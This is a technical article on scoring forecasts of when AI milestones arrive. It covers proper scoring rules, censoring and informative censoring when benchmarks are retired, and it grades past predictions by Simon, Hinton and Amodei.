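Here s runs over all deadlines, and o(s) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The score is in years, and lower is better. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule because the Brier score is one. At each deadline, a forecaster's honest probability has the best expected Brier score, so the honest curve has the best expected CRPS.

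According to *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026), the Brier score at a given deadline also measures how useful the forecast is to someone whose decision depends on that deadline. A government that needs to know whether AI will reach a milestone by 2030 should care more about the score for 2030 than about the sum of the scores across all deadlines.

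If the forecaster meant the last 10% as the chance that the event never happens, each yearly deadline after 2040 adds another 0.01, and the sum grows without limit. The scorer therefore has to set a last deadline in advance. Taggart and colleagues show that the score is still proper for the part of the curve up to that date. Setting a last deadline also makes it possible to score a forecast before the event has happened.

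### Near misses and the log score

The log score can also grade a curve, but it uses only one feature of it: the probability density on the date of the event, which is how steeply the curve is rising at that moment. The score is −ln f(t), where f is the density. The straight-line curve rises by 13.3 percentage points during 2029, so its log score is −ln 0.133 ≈ 2.01. (Everyone must use the same unit. With a density per day instead of per year, the score would be 7.91.)

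Comparing this forecaster with two others shows the difference. Both of the others gave 2029 only a 1% chance, but one put the remaining 99% on 2030 and the other put it on 2040.

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% by 2040 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| 1% in 2029, 99% in 2030 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 1% in 2029, 99% in 2040 | 10.78 | 4.61 |

The CRPS ranks the near miss first and the forecast of 2040 far behind. The log score ranks those two forecasts equally, because they gave the same probability to what happened, and places both below the more cautious curve.

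The CRPS therefore resolves the complaint that a yes/no score gives no credit for being only seven months out. But it can penalise forecasters lightly for ruling out what then happens. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to 2027, 50% to 2040 and nothing to the years between. The Brier score is 0.25 at each of the thirteen deadlines from 2027 to 2039, whatever happens. The CRPS, their sum, is therefore 3.25 whether the event comes in 2027 or in 2033, which the forecaster had called impossible. The log score would be 0.69 for 2027 and infinite for 2033.

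When Metaculus surveyed its users about the two kinds of score, many found it counterintuitive that the log score gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome. Many also found scores like the CRPS unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks. Opinion was fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept its version of the log score.

Both scores also depend on how the scorer filled in the parts of the curve that the forecaster didn't specify. Replacing the straight lines with the gamma curve improves the CRPS from 1.63 to 1.29, because the gamma curve has more probability by 2035. It worsens the log score from 2.01 to 2.16, because the gamma curve rises less steeply in 2029. If the event had come in 2031, just after the bend in the straight-line curve, the log score would have been 3.22 with straight lines and 2.34 with the gamma curve.

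### Years or log-years

Suppose two people make forecasts at the end of 2025. One is certain that AI will reach the milestone at the end of 2026, and the other is certain of the end of 2033. AI reaches it at the end of 2029. Each person's curve jumps from 0 to 100% on the date they chose, so the Brier score is 1 for every deadline between that date and the event, and 0 for all others. The CRPS is then the size of the error, which is three years for the first person and four for the second.

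Measuring the errors in log-years reverses the order. The event took four years. The first person expected it in one year, off by a factor of four, for an error of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The second expected it in eight, off by a factor of two, for an error of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Using log-years gives near deadlines more weight, so that a deadline one year away counts ten times as much as one ten years away. Taggart and colleagues show that a CRPS with unequal weights is still proper as long as every deadline up to the last has some weight, so propriety is not a reason to choose years over log-years or the reverse.

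Log-years seem more natural for comparing forecasts of very different lengths, since mistaking 20 years for 21 is a smaller error than mistaking one year for two. But for someone who has to keep a laboratory funded until the milestone arrives, each extra year costs about the same. Log-years also need a starting date, and changing that date changes the scores. As with the deadline for a vague forecast, the scorer should choose the unit before knowing the outcome.

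The log score avoids this problem. Switching to log-years multiplies each forecast's density on the date of the event by the same number, so every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

### Forecasts that name a single date

Many forecasters will give only one date. Which date they should give depends on how the scorer measures the error.

If the penalty is the absolute error, the best date to give is the median of the forecaster's distribution. Moving the date one day later reduces the error by a day if the event happens after the original date, and increases it by a day otherwise. The move reduces the expected error as long as the event is more likely than not to happen after the original date, so the forecaster should stop where the two chances are equal.

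If the penalty is the squared error, the best date is the mean, which can be much later than the median. The straight-line curve has its median at the end of 2030. If it continues to 100% in mid-2043, its mean is in early 2033. Spreading the last 10% evenly over the hundred years after 2040 moves the mean to the end of 2037 without changing the median. With any chance of "never", the mean is infinite. Absolute error is therefore the safer choice for AI timelines.

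A scorer can also ask for other points on the curve and grade them with what Taggart and colleagues call quantile loss, which doesn't require fitting a curve. For a 90% date, the loss is 0.9 for each year the event comes after that date and 0.1 for each year it comes before. For a 10% date these weights are swapped, and for a median both are 0.5. If a forecaster gives 2027, 2030 and 2040 as the 10%, 50% and 90% dates and the event comes at the end of 2029, the losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, or 1.8 in total.

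Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, used a different penalty in a benchmark that tests language models on past Metaculus questions. For questions about timing, a model gives one date, and its error is

E = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.05d)) − 1

where d is the number of days between that date and the right one. The error is 0 for a perfect answer and can't exceed 1, which stops a few wild guesses from dominating the average. But it reaches that ceiling very quickly. Being ten days out costs 0.24, thirty days 0.64 and ninety days 0.98. After six months the error is 1.00 to two decimal places, and it is still 1.00 after fifty years.

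On a shared set of questions, 14 of the 16 models scored 1.00. Yuan and colleagues inferred from this that the models did little better than an uninformed guess. They may be right, but a model that was always six months off would also have scored 1.00, and on many AI questions that would be excellent accuracy. The best model scored 0.87 on only four questions, which it could have done by missing one date by three weeks and the other three by decades.

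When a forecaster's uncertainty spans years, the best date to give under this penalty is close to the mode, the peak of their probability density, and not generally the median or the mean. Almost every possible outcome incurs the full penalty of 1, and the forecaster does better only if the event falls within a few weeks of the chosen date. The expected penalty is therefore about 1 minus 55 times the probability density per day at that date. Taggart and colleagues note that no scoring function rewards people for reporting exactly the mode, but this formula comes close when beliefs are spread widely. When beliefs span only a few days, the penalty is nearly proportional to the error, and the best date is close to the median.

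The peak can be a poor summary of what someone believes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a company will release a certain model on the day of its conference in June 2027, and spreads the other 70% evenly over 2028 to 2037. The median is in late 2030. Under the benchmark's formula, the expected penalty is about 0.99 for naming the median date and about 0.70 for naming the day of the conference. The forecaster therefore does best by naming the day of the conference, even though they think the release will probably come later.

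## Scoring a forecast before the event has happened

A scorer can grade part of a forecast curve that runs to 2100 before then by picking a cutoff date and grading the curve up to that date, whether or not AI has reached the milestone. If it hasn't, the scorer knows only that the milestone will come after the cutoff or never. Statisticians call this right-censoring. It is routine in medical studies, which often end while some patients are still alive, so researchers know that those patients outlived the study but not by how much.

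Grading only the settled forecasts wastes data and, worse, gives the wrong answer.

### Grading only what has arrived

A question with a deadline can resolve Yes on any day but can resolve No only at the end, so the answers that come in early are nearly all Yes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 AI milestones a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and three arrive by the end of 2026. Judged on those three, the forecaster looks far too cautious, with an average Brier score of 0.49. If three more arrive by the end of 2030 and the other 14 don't, the forecaster was perfectly calibrated, and the average score over all 20 is 0.21.

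Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events with random deadlines and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. He measured the forecaster's calibration at ten dates. Until the last date, when every deadline had passed, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted.

He found the same effect in 2,018 yes/no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Thirty-five of them had later deadlines but had already resolved Yes, including one on whether the US government would ban TikTok or force its sale before 2025. These made up 1.7% of the questions, but including them raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. A set of AI questions with deadlines in the 2030s would probably contain a much larger share of such cases.

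Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline falls after the cutoff date, even if the answer is already known. Choosing questions because they will resolve in time is not a substitute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that forecasting sites already favour topics that interest competitive forecasters, and that keeping only questions that can resolve within a test period can make the selection even more lopsided.

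Leaving out unresolved questions discards much of the data when most deadlines are far away. Lehmann therefore prefers to collect forecasts as curves, because a scorer can read off the probability for any cutoff date. But people can misuse curves in the same way, by grading them only where the event has happened.

Taggart and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 imaginary products. Each product's life has three stages, which last three months, two months and one month on average, and five forecasters predict when it will fail:

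- Hannah knows how long the first two stages lasted and has the right distribution for the third, so her forecasts are the best possible with that knowledge.
- Penny knows the same as Hannah but thinks the third stage lasts half a month on average, so she predicts failure too early.
- Omar also knows the same but thinks the third stage lasts three months on average, so he predicts failure too late.
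- Muli knows only how long the first stage lasted, and is right about the distribution of the rest.
- Lucy knows only the distribution of lifetimes for all the products together.

After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If a scorer grades only those, Penny's average CRPS (the Brier score added up over every deadline) is 0.237 and Hannah's is 0.315. Lower is better, so Penny, who systematically predicts too early, beats Hannah, the ideal forecaster. The products that have failed by then tend to have an unusually short third stage, which Penny always expects. Similarly, grading people only on the AI milestones that have arrived favours those who expect every milestone soon.

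### Counting everything later as "not yet"

The remedy is to reduce the forecast to what a scorer can check on the cutoff date. The scorer keeps the curve unchanged up to that date and combines all the probability beyond it, including any chance that the milestone never arrives, into a single outcome, "not yet". The scorer also records the result as either a date up to the cutoff or "not yet", then applies a proper scoring rule to the reduced forecast and result.

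This works because the scorer always knows the complete reduced result on the cutoff date, so the rule is still proper, as it would be on any settled question. The forecaster doesn't need to have said anything about later dates.

Applied to the log score, this gives the censored log score. With c for the cutoff date, it is

−ln f(t) if the milestone arrives at a date t before c

−ln(1 − F(c)) if it hasn't arrived by c

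Here f is the probability density and 1 − F(c) is the survival probability. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance that the milestone would not have arrived by c loses 0.11 if it hasn't, whatever the shape of their curve.

Applied to the CRPS, it gives the threshold-weighted CRPS, which is the ordinary CRPS with the cutoff as its last deadline:

∫₀ᶜ (F(s) − o(s))² ds

As before, o(s) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and time runs from the day of the forecast. If the event hasn't happened yet, o(s) is 0 at every time so far, and the score is the sum of the squared probabilities the forecaster gave to the event happening by each time s.

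Hannah again scores better than Penny under both rules. With a cutoff of six months, her threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.232 against Penny's 0.275, and her censored log score is 0.546 against Penny's 0.711.

| Forecaster | CRPS, only products that failed by 4 months | Threshold-weighted CRPS, 6 months | Threshold-weighted CRPS, 12 months | CRPS, all products, no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 | 0.495 |
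| Penny | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 | 0.576 |
| Muli | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 | 0.949 |
| Omar | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 | 1.001 |
| Lucy | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 | 1.374 |

### Three years without the milestone

Suppose two people forecast the same AI milestone on the same day. One has a median of three years and the other a median of 20. Both use exponential curves, which suit someone who thinks that the milestone, as long as it hasn't arrived, is equally likely to arrive in any coming month. For a median of m years,

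F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Suppose three years pass and the milestone hasn't arrived. The three-year forecaster gave this a 50% chance and has a censored log score of 0.69. The 20-year forecaster gave it 90% and scores 0.10. As with Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, the difference between the log scores gives the strength of the evidence. Here the evidence is quite weak, favouring the 20-year forecaster by 0.90/0.50, or 1.8 to 1. An onlooker who initially gave each forecaster a 50% chance of being right should now give the three-year forecaster 36%.

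If the milestone had arrived at exactly three years, the evidence would have been stronger and would have favoured the three-year forecaster instead, by 3.7 to 1. The three-year forecaster's probability density at three years is 0.116 per year, compared with 0.031 for the 20-year forecaster.

| Years since the forecast | Log score if "not yet", 3-year median | Log score if "not yet", 20-year median | Evidence if "not yet" | Evidence if it arrives at that moment |
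|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 1.2 to 1 for the 20-year forecaster | 5.5 to 1 for the 3-year forecaster |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.8 to 1 for the 20-year forecaster | 3.7 to 1 for the 3-year forecaster |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.17 | 2.7 to 1 for the 20-year forecaster | 2.5 to 1 for the 3-year forecaster |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.35 | 7.1 to 1 for the 20-year forecaster | 1.1 to 1 for the 20-year forecaster |

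The evidence against the three-year forecaster would reach 20 to 1 only after a little over 15 years without the milestone. If the milestone arrives at any time in the first nine and a half years, the three-year forecaster gets the better log score, even if it arrives more than six years after their median. People who say short timelines have failed because a median date has passed are therefore claiming too much, since a forecaster with a three-year median gives a 50% chance that the milestone will take longer than three years.

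After three years without the milestone, the threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.295 for the three-year forecaster and 0.010 for the 20-year forecaster. The first score is about 30 times the second, but a ratio of CRPS values, unlike a difference in log scores, doesn't measure the strength of evidence. The worst possible score would be 3, for a forecaster who had been certain that the milestone would arrive immediately.

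If the milestone had arrived after one year, the three-year forecaster would have scored 0.84 and the 20-year forecaster 1.74. If it had arrived on the day of the cutoff, the scores would have been 0.295 and 0.010 again, because the threshold-weighted CRPS counts only deadlines before the cutoff, and the milestone had not arrived by any of them. The two rules would then disagree about who did better. A later cutoff resolves this disagreement. If the cutoff is at ten years and the milestone arrives after three, the scores are 0.81 and 4.51.

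### A plausible rule that fails

The survival-CRPS, which Avati and colleagues proposed in 2020, is identical to the threshold-weighted CRPS if the event hasn't happened by the cutoff. If it has happened, the survival-CRPS uses the full CRPS, which includes all the deadlines after the cutoff. That seems reasonable, since the scorer then knows the right answer for those deadlines too.

This scoring is flawed because probability on late dates can now only worsen the forecaster's score. Suppose the cutoff is three years for the 20-year forecaster. If the milestone arrives by then, the survival-CRPS adds a penalty for every deadline after year three at which the forecaster still had some probability on "not yet", and these penalties total 11.7 years. If the milestone doesn't arrive, the score leaves out those deadlines, so the forecaster gets no credit for the probability they put on later dates.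 They can avoid the penalty by stating their honest curve up to the cutoff and jumping to 100% there. This lie doesn't change the score if the milestone fails to arrive, and it reduces the penalty by 11.7 years if it does. The forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of arrival by the cutoff, so the expected reduction is about 1.2 years.

Avati and colleagues had said that their score, the survival-CRPS, was proper. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that it isn't, using a constructed case in which a false curve scores better (1.646) than the true one (3.884). In the product simulation, with a cutoff of two months, Penny again scores better than Hannah on the survival-CRPS, by 0.005 to 0.007.

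### Medians work, expected dates don't

A forecaster who gives only a median date can also get a score at the cutoff. The scorer replaces any date after the cutoff, whether forecast or real, with the cutoff date and then measures the error as usual. Suppose the cutoff is the end of 2026 and the milestone hasn't happened by then. A median at the end of 2024 has an error of two years, while a median of 2035 counts as the end of 2026 and has no error.

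The replacement is legitimate because it doesn't change the definition of a median. If more than half of a forecaster's probability lies after the cutoff, more than half of the reduced forecast's probability is on "not yet", so its median is the cutoff date. The same applies to quartiles and to 10% or 90% dates. Taggart and colleagues show that honest forecasters can still get the best expected score with these dates.

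But a scorer learns much less from one date than from a curve. In this example, medians of 2035 and 2060 both count as the end of 2026, so they get the same score, though their curves might give quite different chances of arrival by 2026. The same happened in the simulation to the dates by which Lucy and Muli were 90% sure that a product would fail. With a six-month cutoff, about 97% of their pairs of dates became identical. The difference between the two forecasters was not significant even with 10,000 products, though it was with 500,000.

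Expected dates, meaning the averages of forecasters' distributions, can't be scored fairly if the scorer only checks deadlines up to a cutoff. Suppose two forecasters both put 90% on a milestone arriving exactly one year from now. One puts the last 10% on year 11 and the other on year 51, so their expected dates are two years and six years from now. With a cutoff at year ten, their curves are identical at every deadline the scorer can check, so no outcome could favour one over the other. A rule that rewarded honest averages would have to give the first forecaster the best expected score for answering two years and the second for answering six. Taggart and colleagues prove that no such rule exists. The medians don't have this problem here, because both are one year.

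### How the cutoff can change the winner

In the simulation, Hannah leads at both the six-month and twelve-month cutoffs, as she should, but the order of the others changes. Omar is ahead of Muli at six months (0.380 to 0.440) and behind him at twelve (0.943 to 0.920).

Omar knows more about each product than Muli does, but he always overestimates how long the last stage will take. His extra knowledge matters most at early deadlines and his bias at late ones. Taggart and colleagues compared the two forecasters' Brier scores separately for each deadline and found that Omar did better up to about six and a half months and Muli did better after seven.

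Someone who is well informed about what AI companies are working on but overestimates how long the remaining problems will take to solve could resemble Omar. Under a proper scoring rule, an ideal forecaster has the best expected score at any cutoff, but the ranking of two forecasters who are each missing something can change with the cutoff. Whoever chooses the cutoff after seeing the results can therefore sometimes choose the winner. It is better to announce the cutoff in advance, or to publish the Brier score at every deadline so that readers can see where the lead changes.

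### When the cutoff dates differ

Forecasts in real collections rarely share one cutoff. If a scorer grades them all at the end of 2026, a forecast made at the end of 2016 has had ten years and one made at the end of 2023 has had three. The scorer can apply the same rules using each forecast's own cutoff, but the CRPS adds up penalties over more years for the older forecast. The totals are therefore comparable only between people who forecast the same milestone over the same period.

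Scoring gets harder when nobody planned the cutoffs, such as when a website closes or the volunteer tracking a milestone loses interest. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, start from the same principle of reducing the forecast before scoring it. The scorer knows the cutoff if tracking stops before the milestone arrives, but if the milestone arrives first, the scorer may never find out how long tracking would have lasted.

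The censored log score doesn't require this information, because it depends only on the density at the date of arrival. Rindt and colleagues prove that it is also proper with random cutoffs, provided the cutoffs meet a condition discussed below. This makes it the simplest choice for a mixed collection.

The CRPS does need to know, because its penalties continue after the event until the cutoff. Jonkers and colleagues solve this by averaging over the cutoffs that could have occurred. If G(s) is the chance that tracking lasts longer than s, the score for a milestone that arrives at date t is

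∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ [G(s)/G(t)] (1 − F(s))² ds

The fraction G(s)/G(t) is the chance that someone who was still tracking the milestone at t would also have been tracking it at s. Suppose the milestone arrives after one year, and tracking would otherwise have been equally likely to stop after two years or three. The three-year forecaster would score 0.52 with a cutoff at year two and 0.84 with a cutoff at year three, so the score is the average, 0.68.

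For a single yes/no deadline, the standard correction gives more weight to questions that could have been dropped but were kept. Suppose 100 similar milestones each have a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and 20 arrive in the first year. The organisers can't keep following all of the other 80, so they pick 40 at random and drop the rest. Of those 40, 15 arrive during the next two years and 25 don't. The scorer now has 35 arrivals and 25 non-arrivals, so a correct forecast of 50% looks too low because 58% of the settled milestones arrived.

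Each of the 40 left after the cull also represents one that was removed, so the scorer counts it twice. The 20 early arrivals could not have been removed, so the scorer counts them once. That gives 20 + 30 = 50 arrivals and 50 non-arrivals, which is correct.

### The independence assumption

The correction worked because the organisers chose at random. More generally, these methods assume independent censoring, which means that, given what the scorer knows about each question, the time when tracking stops carries no information about when the milestone would have arrived. A cutoff date fixed in advance meets this condition.

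The words "given what the scorer knows" allow for differences between groups of questions. If organisers drop coding questions more often than robotics questions, the scorer can calculate the weights separately for each group. Weights that don't account for such a difference can make a false forecast score better than the true one. In an example from Rindt and colleagues, the false forecast gets a Brier score of 0.204 and the true one gets 0.220, where lower is better.

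The weights also mustn't come from the forecasts being scored. Jonkers and colleagues tested five scores that use each forecast to fill in the information missing when it is scored. In one set-up, three of the five ranked the true forecast last, behind four others designed to exploit this. The scores that used the same weights for every forecast ranked the true one first in all the set-ups tested.

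### When progress ends the measurement

AI forecasts often break the independence assumption because people stop using a test when AI gets good at it. The end of measurement is then evidence about when the milestone would have arrived, which is called informative censoring.

SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can solve software engineering tasks, is one example. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024, and it became a standard measure for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about a sixth of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected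 correct solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because models had already solved most of the tasks that worked properly. Suppose several people had forecast when a model would score 90% on the test. A scorer who treats that month as an ordinary cutoff and records "not yet" would wrongly credit those who expected slow progress.

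The evaluation group METR has a similar problem with its "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, so METR has to keep building new ones. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon of any model by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by early March, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

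That interval contains her whole range of 15 to 40 hours, so the measurement could hardly distinguish a forecast that was already too low from one that was on track. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) still described abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. If a question about reaching 100 hours closes because METR has run out of hard enough tasks, it will probably close when models are near 100 hours.

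Dropping questions can greatly distort a forecaster's score. In the earlier example of 100 milestones with a 50% chance each, suppose that 50 are on course to arrive within three years, but the organisers drop 30 of these because the tests have become too easy. Only 20 of the remaining 70 milestones arrive, or 29%, so the forecaster who correctly said 50% seems to have expected progress too fast. If the organisers dropped every question just before its milestone arrived, the record would consist entirely of "not yet", and someone who said "never" every time would get a perfect log score of 0.

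Weighting can't correct this bias, because the remaining questions are about tests that are still hard for AI and can't stand in for the dropped ones. The bias can also run the other way. If researchers abandon a test because nobody is making progress on it, dropping the question hides a slow outcome and makes forecasts of a fast one look better than they were. Jonkers and colleagues point out that it's generally impossible to tell from the data alone how large such a bias is. Question writers cause the same problem when they annul a question because events have made it awkward to judge.

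A scorer can at least report how much the scores depend on the missing answer. If a question closes after three years because models have nearly mastered the test, the scorer can grade it once as "not yet" and once as if the milestone arrived that day. The three-year forecaster's log score is 0.69 under the first assumption and 2.16 under the second, while the 20-year forecaster's is 0.10 under the first and 3.47 under the second. Which forecaster did better depends on the assumption, so it is probably best to leave the question out of any ranking and report both results. Better still, someone can keep running the old test, or a harder one that measures the same ability, until the scorer can tell when the milestone arrived.

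### Secret and late-reported achievements

Scorers may also miss a milestone that has already arrived. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and they don't publish everything those models can do. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An outside scorer would struggle to find the month in which AI first doubled the pace of research at a company.

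Often the best that outsiders can do is to put the date between two others. This is interval censoring. In medicine, a doctor who finds an infection at a check-up knows only that it began after the last check-up. The log score handles this easily. If the milestone arrived somewhere between dates a and b, the score is

−ln(F(b) − F(a))

*A Strictly Proper Scoring Rule and a Calibration Metric* (Yanagisawa and Akiyama, 2026) proved that, under some common assumptions, this score is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest forecast gets the best expected score. Suppose outside testers confirm that no company has reached the milestone two years after the forecast, and at three years a company reveals that it reached it during the third year. The three-year forecaster gave that year a 13.0% chance and scores 2.04, while the 20-year forecaster gave it 3.2% and scores 3.45. The evidence favours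 the three-year forecaster by 4.1 to 1, close to the 3.7 to 1 for an arrival at exactly three years, so not knowing the month makes little difference here.

With the CRPS, the scorer doesn't know the right answer for deadlines between the two dates. If the testers check on a fixed schedule, such as every December, the scorer can add up the Brier scores for only the check dates.

If companies take up to six months to announce their achievements, the scorer should also move the cutoff back by six months, because hearing nothing by the third anniversary shows only that companies hadn't reached the milestone within the first two and a half years. The log scores then become 0.58 for the three-year forecaster and 0.09 for the 20-year forecaster, and the evidence favoring the 20-year forecaster falls from 1.8:1 to 1.6:1.

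The scorer must then also ignore any milestone that a company reached and announced within those last six months, even though the news is public. Counting quick announcements before the slow ones have been made would favour early arrivals again, much as grading only the failed products favoured Penny. The ignored milestones can count at the next cutoff.

Moving the cutoff earlier works only if there is a limit on the delay between an achievement and its disclosure. A company could keep an achievement secret for years, or never reveal it, and then no cutoff is early enough. In that case a scorer can grade only forecasts of when the achievement becomes public, which may be much later than when it happens, so forecasters need to know from the start which date they are predicting.

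## Deadlines that have passed

When a deadline passes without the event, forecasters often say they were right but early. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked political experts' forecasts for 20 years, found that this is one of seven defences experts use to protect their reputations. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, lists the other six: that the test was logically flawed, an unlikely shock intervened, the event nearly happened, the future is unpredictable, the mistake was on the safe side, or the forecaster was unlucky.

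Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. He sorted them along a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, to "foxes", who combine many. After a failed forecast, foxes shifted their views by 59% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Hedgehogs shifted by only 19% after a failed forecast, but by 80% after a successful one. Tetlock then tried giving partial credit for near misses. This helped hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large credits brought them level with foxes.

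### When the defence holds

Being "right, but early" is a fair defence if the original forecast left a real chance that the event would come later. Suppose three people forecast a milestone, and AI reaches it after 15 years:

| Forecaster | Within 10 years | Years 11 to 20 | Later or never | Log score for years 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Certain | 95% | 3% | 2% | 3.51 |
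| Sceptical | 5% | 5% | 90% | 3.00 |

The hopeful forecaster, unlike the certain one, can fairly claim to have been early, because they thought a longer wait was as likely as not. The certain forecaster scores worse than the sceptic, who doubted that the milestone would ever arrive but gave a higher probability to the decade when it did.

The certain forecaster could reasonably object to this comparison, because the log score, unlike the CRPS, gives no credit for being close. But if each person spreads their probability evenly within each decade, the certain forecaster's CRPS with a cutoff at year 20 (7.6) is still worse than the sceptic's (4.2). With a cutoff at year 30, the certain forecaster's score stays at 7.6 while the sceptic's rises to about 12, because the sceptic would have gone on doubting a milestone that AI had already reached. The certain forecaster therefore did better than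 the sceptic only on the CRPS with the later cutoff, and did worse than the hopeful forecaster on every measure.

Famous forecasts rarely include a probability distribution over dates, so a scorer has to judge from the wording how likely the forecaster thought a later date was. The scorer also needs to check the predicted event, because a forecast that looks too early may have been wrong about what would happen.

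### A computer as chess champion

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the full sentence, which adds "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon and his fellow pioneer Allen Newell published the forecast in 1958, so people give its deadline as either 1967 or 1968. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about 40 years after the forecast.

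The error was almost entirely in the date. A strict reader could object that Deep Blue never became champion, because the match wasn't for the title, but Simon's exception seems meant for such cases. Read literally, the exception would also save the forecast from failing if the rules barred computers in 1967, even though no program of the time played anywhere near championship level.

The computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon about the forecast by email. Simon replied that he regarded his four predictions from that talk, including the one on chess, as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He added that in an equivalent position today he would make them again for the same reasons. He may have meant that the evidence available in 1957 justified them. But someone who forecast ten years again, knowing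 that the last such forecast took forty years to come true, would be ignoring the best available evidence about the pace of progress.

### Deep learning and radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. MRI Questions, an educational website, quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious that within 5 years deep learning is going to do better". He added, "It might be ten years". His main five-year deadline passed in November 2021, and the ten-year alternative passed in November 2026.

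Gans, an economist who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his recommendation to stop training radiologists. The recommendation also depends on the demand for scans and on what else radiologists do, and Hinton was not an expert on either.

As a forecast about jobs, Hinton's statement was wrong about the event as well as the date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reported an economist's estimate that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The headline of Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts the forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. That shortage is weak evidence against Hinton, because technicians mostly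 operate the scanners rather than interpret the images.

As a forecast about reading scans, Hinton's statement was closer to being early. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. In September 2026, Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊*, an article about a general-purpose medical imaging model from Alibaba, reported that Hinton's prediction hadn't come true. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Smithsonian magazine that even an AI that is more reliable than a skilled radiologist on certain images will make some mistakes that people wouldn't. Deep learning may well have met Hinton's forecast for certain kinds of image, but not for the whole job of interpreting scans.

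Scorers disagree about how to test Hinton's forecast about radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) quotes his claim that deep learning would do better than radiologists, but it tests employment and marks the forecast as missed because the number of radiologists had not fallen by about 2021. A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, allows the full ten years and tests whether deep learning could replace radiologists if regulations permitted it. The forecast also fails that test, because radiologists do much more than read scans.

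According to an extract in New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025), Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly about radiology, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong on timing but not direction. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called his forecast "a bad prediction" and agreed that he had been "way early". He explained that cheaper readings had led to more scans, and that his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans.

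This explanation is unusually frank, but Hinton's new forecasts have no deadline, so they can't be shown to be too early. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reported that in 2025 he expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most images. By 2026 he had come to expect AI to read nearly all scans "in the end".

### AI writing 90% of code

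In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that in 12 months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The "may" makes the 12-month forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, but the 90% forecast had a deadline of September 2025.

If the forecast covered all code, it missed by a wide margin. After the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. These figures are rough, but neither is near 90%.

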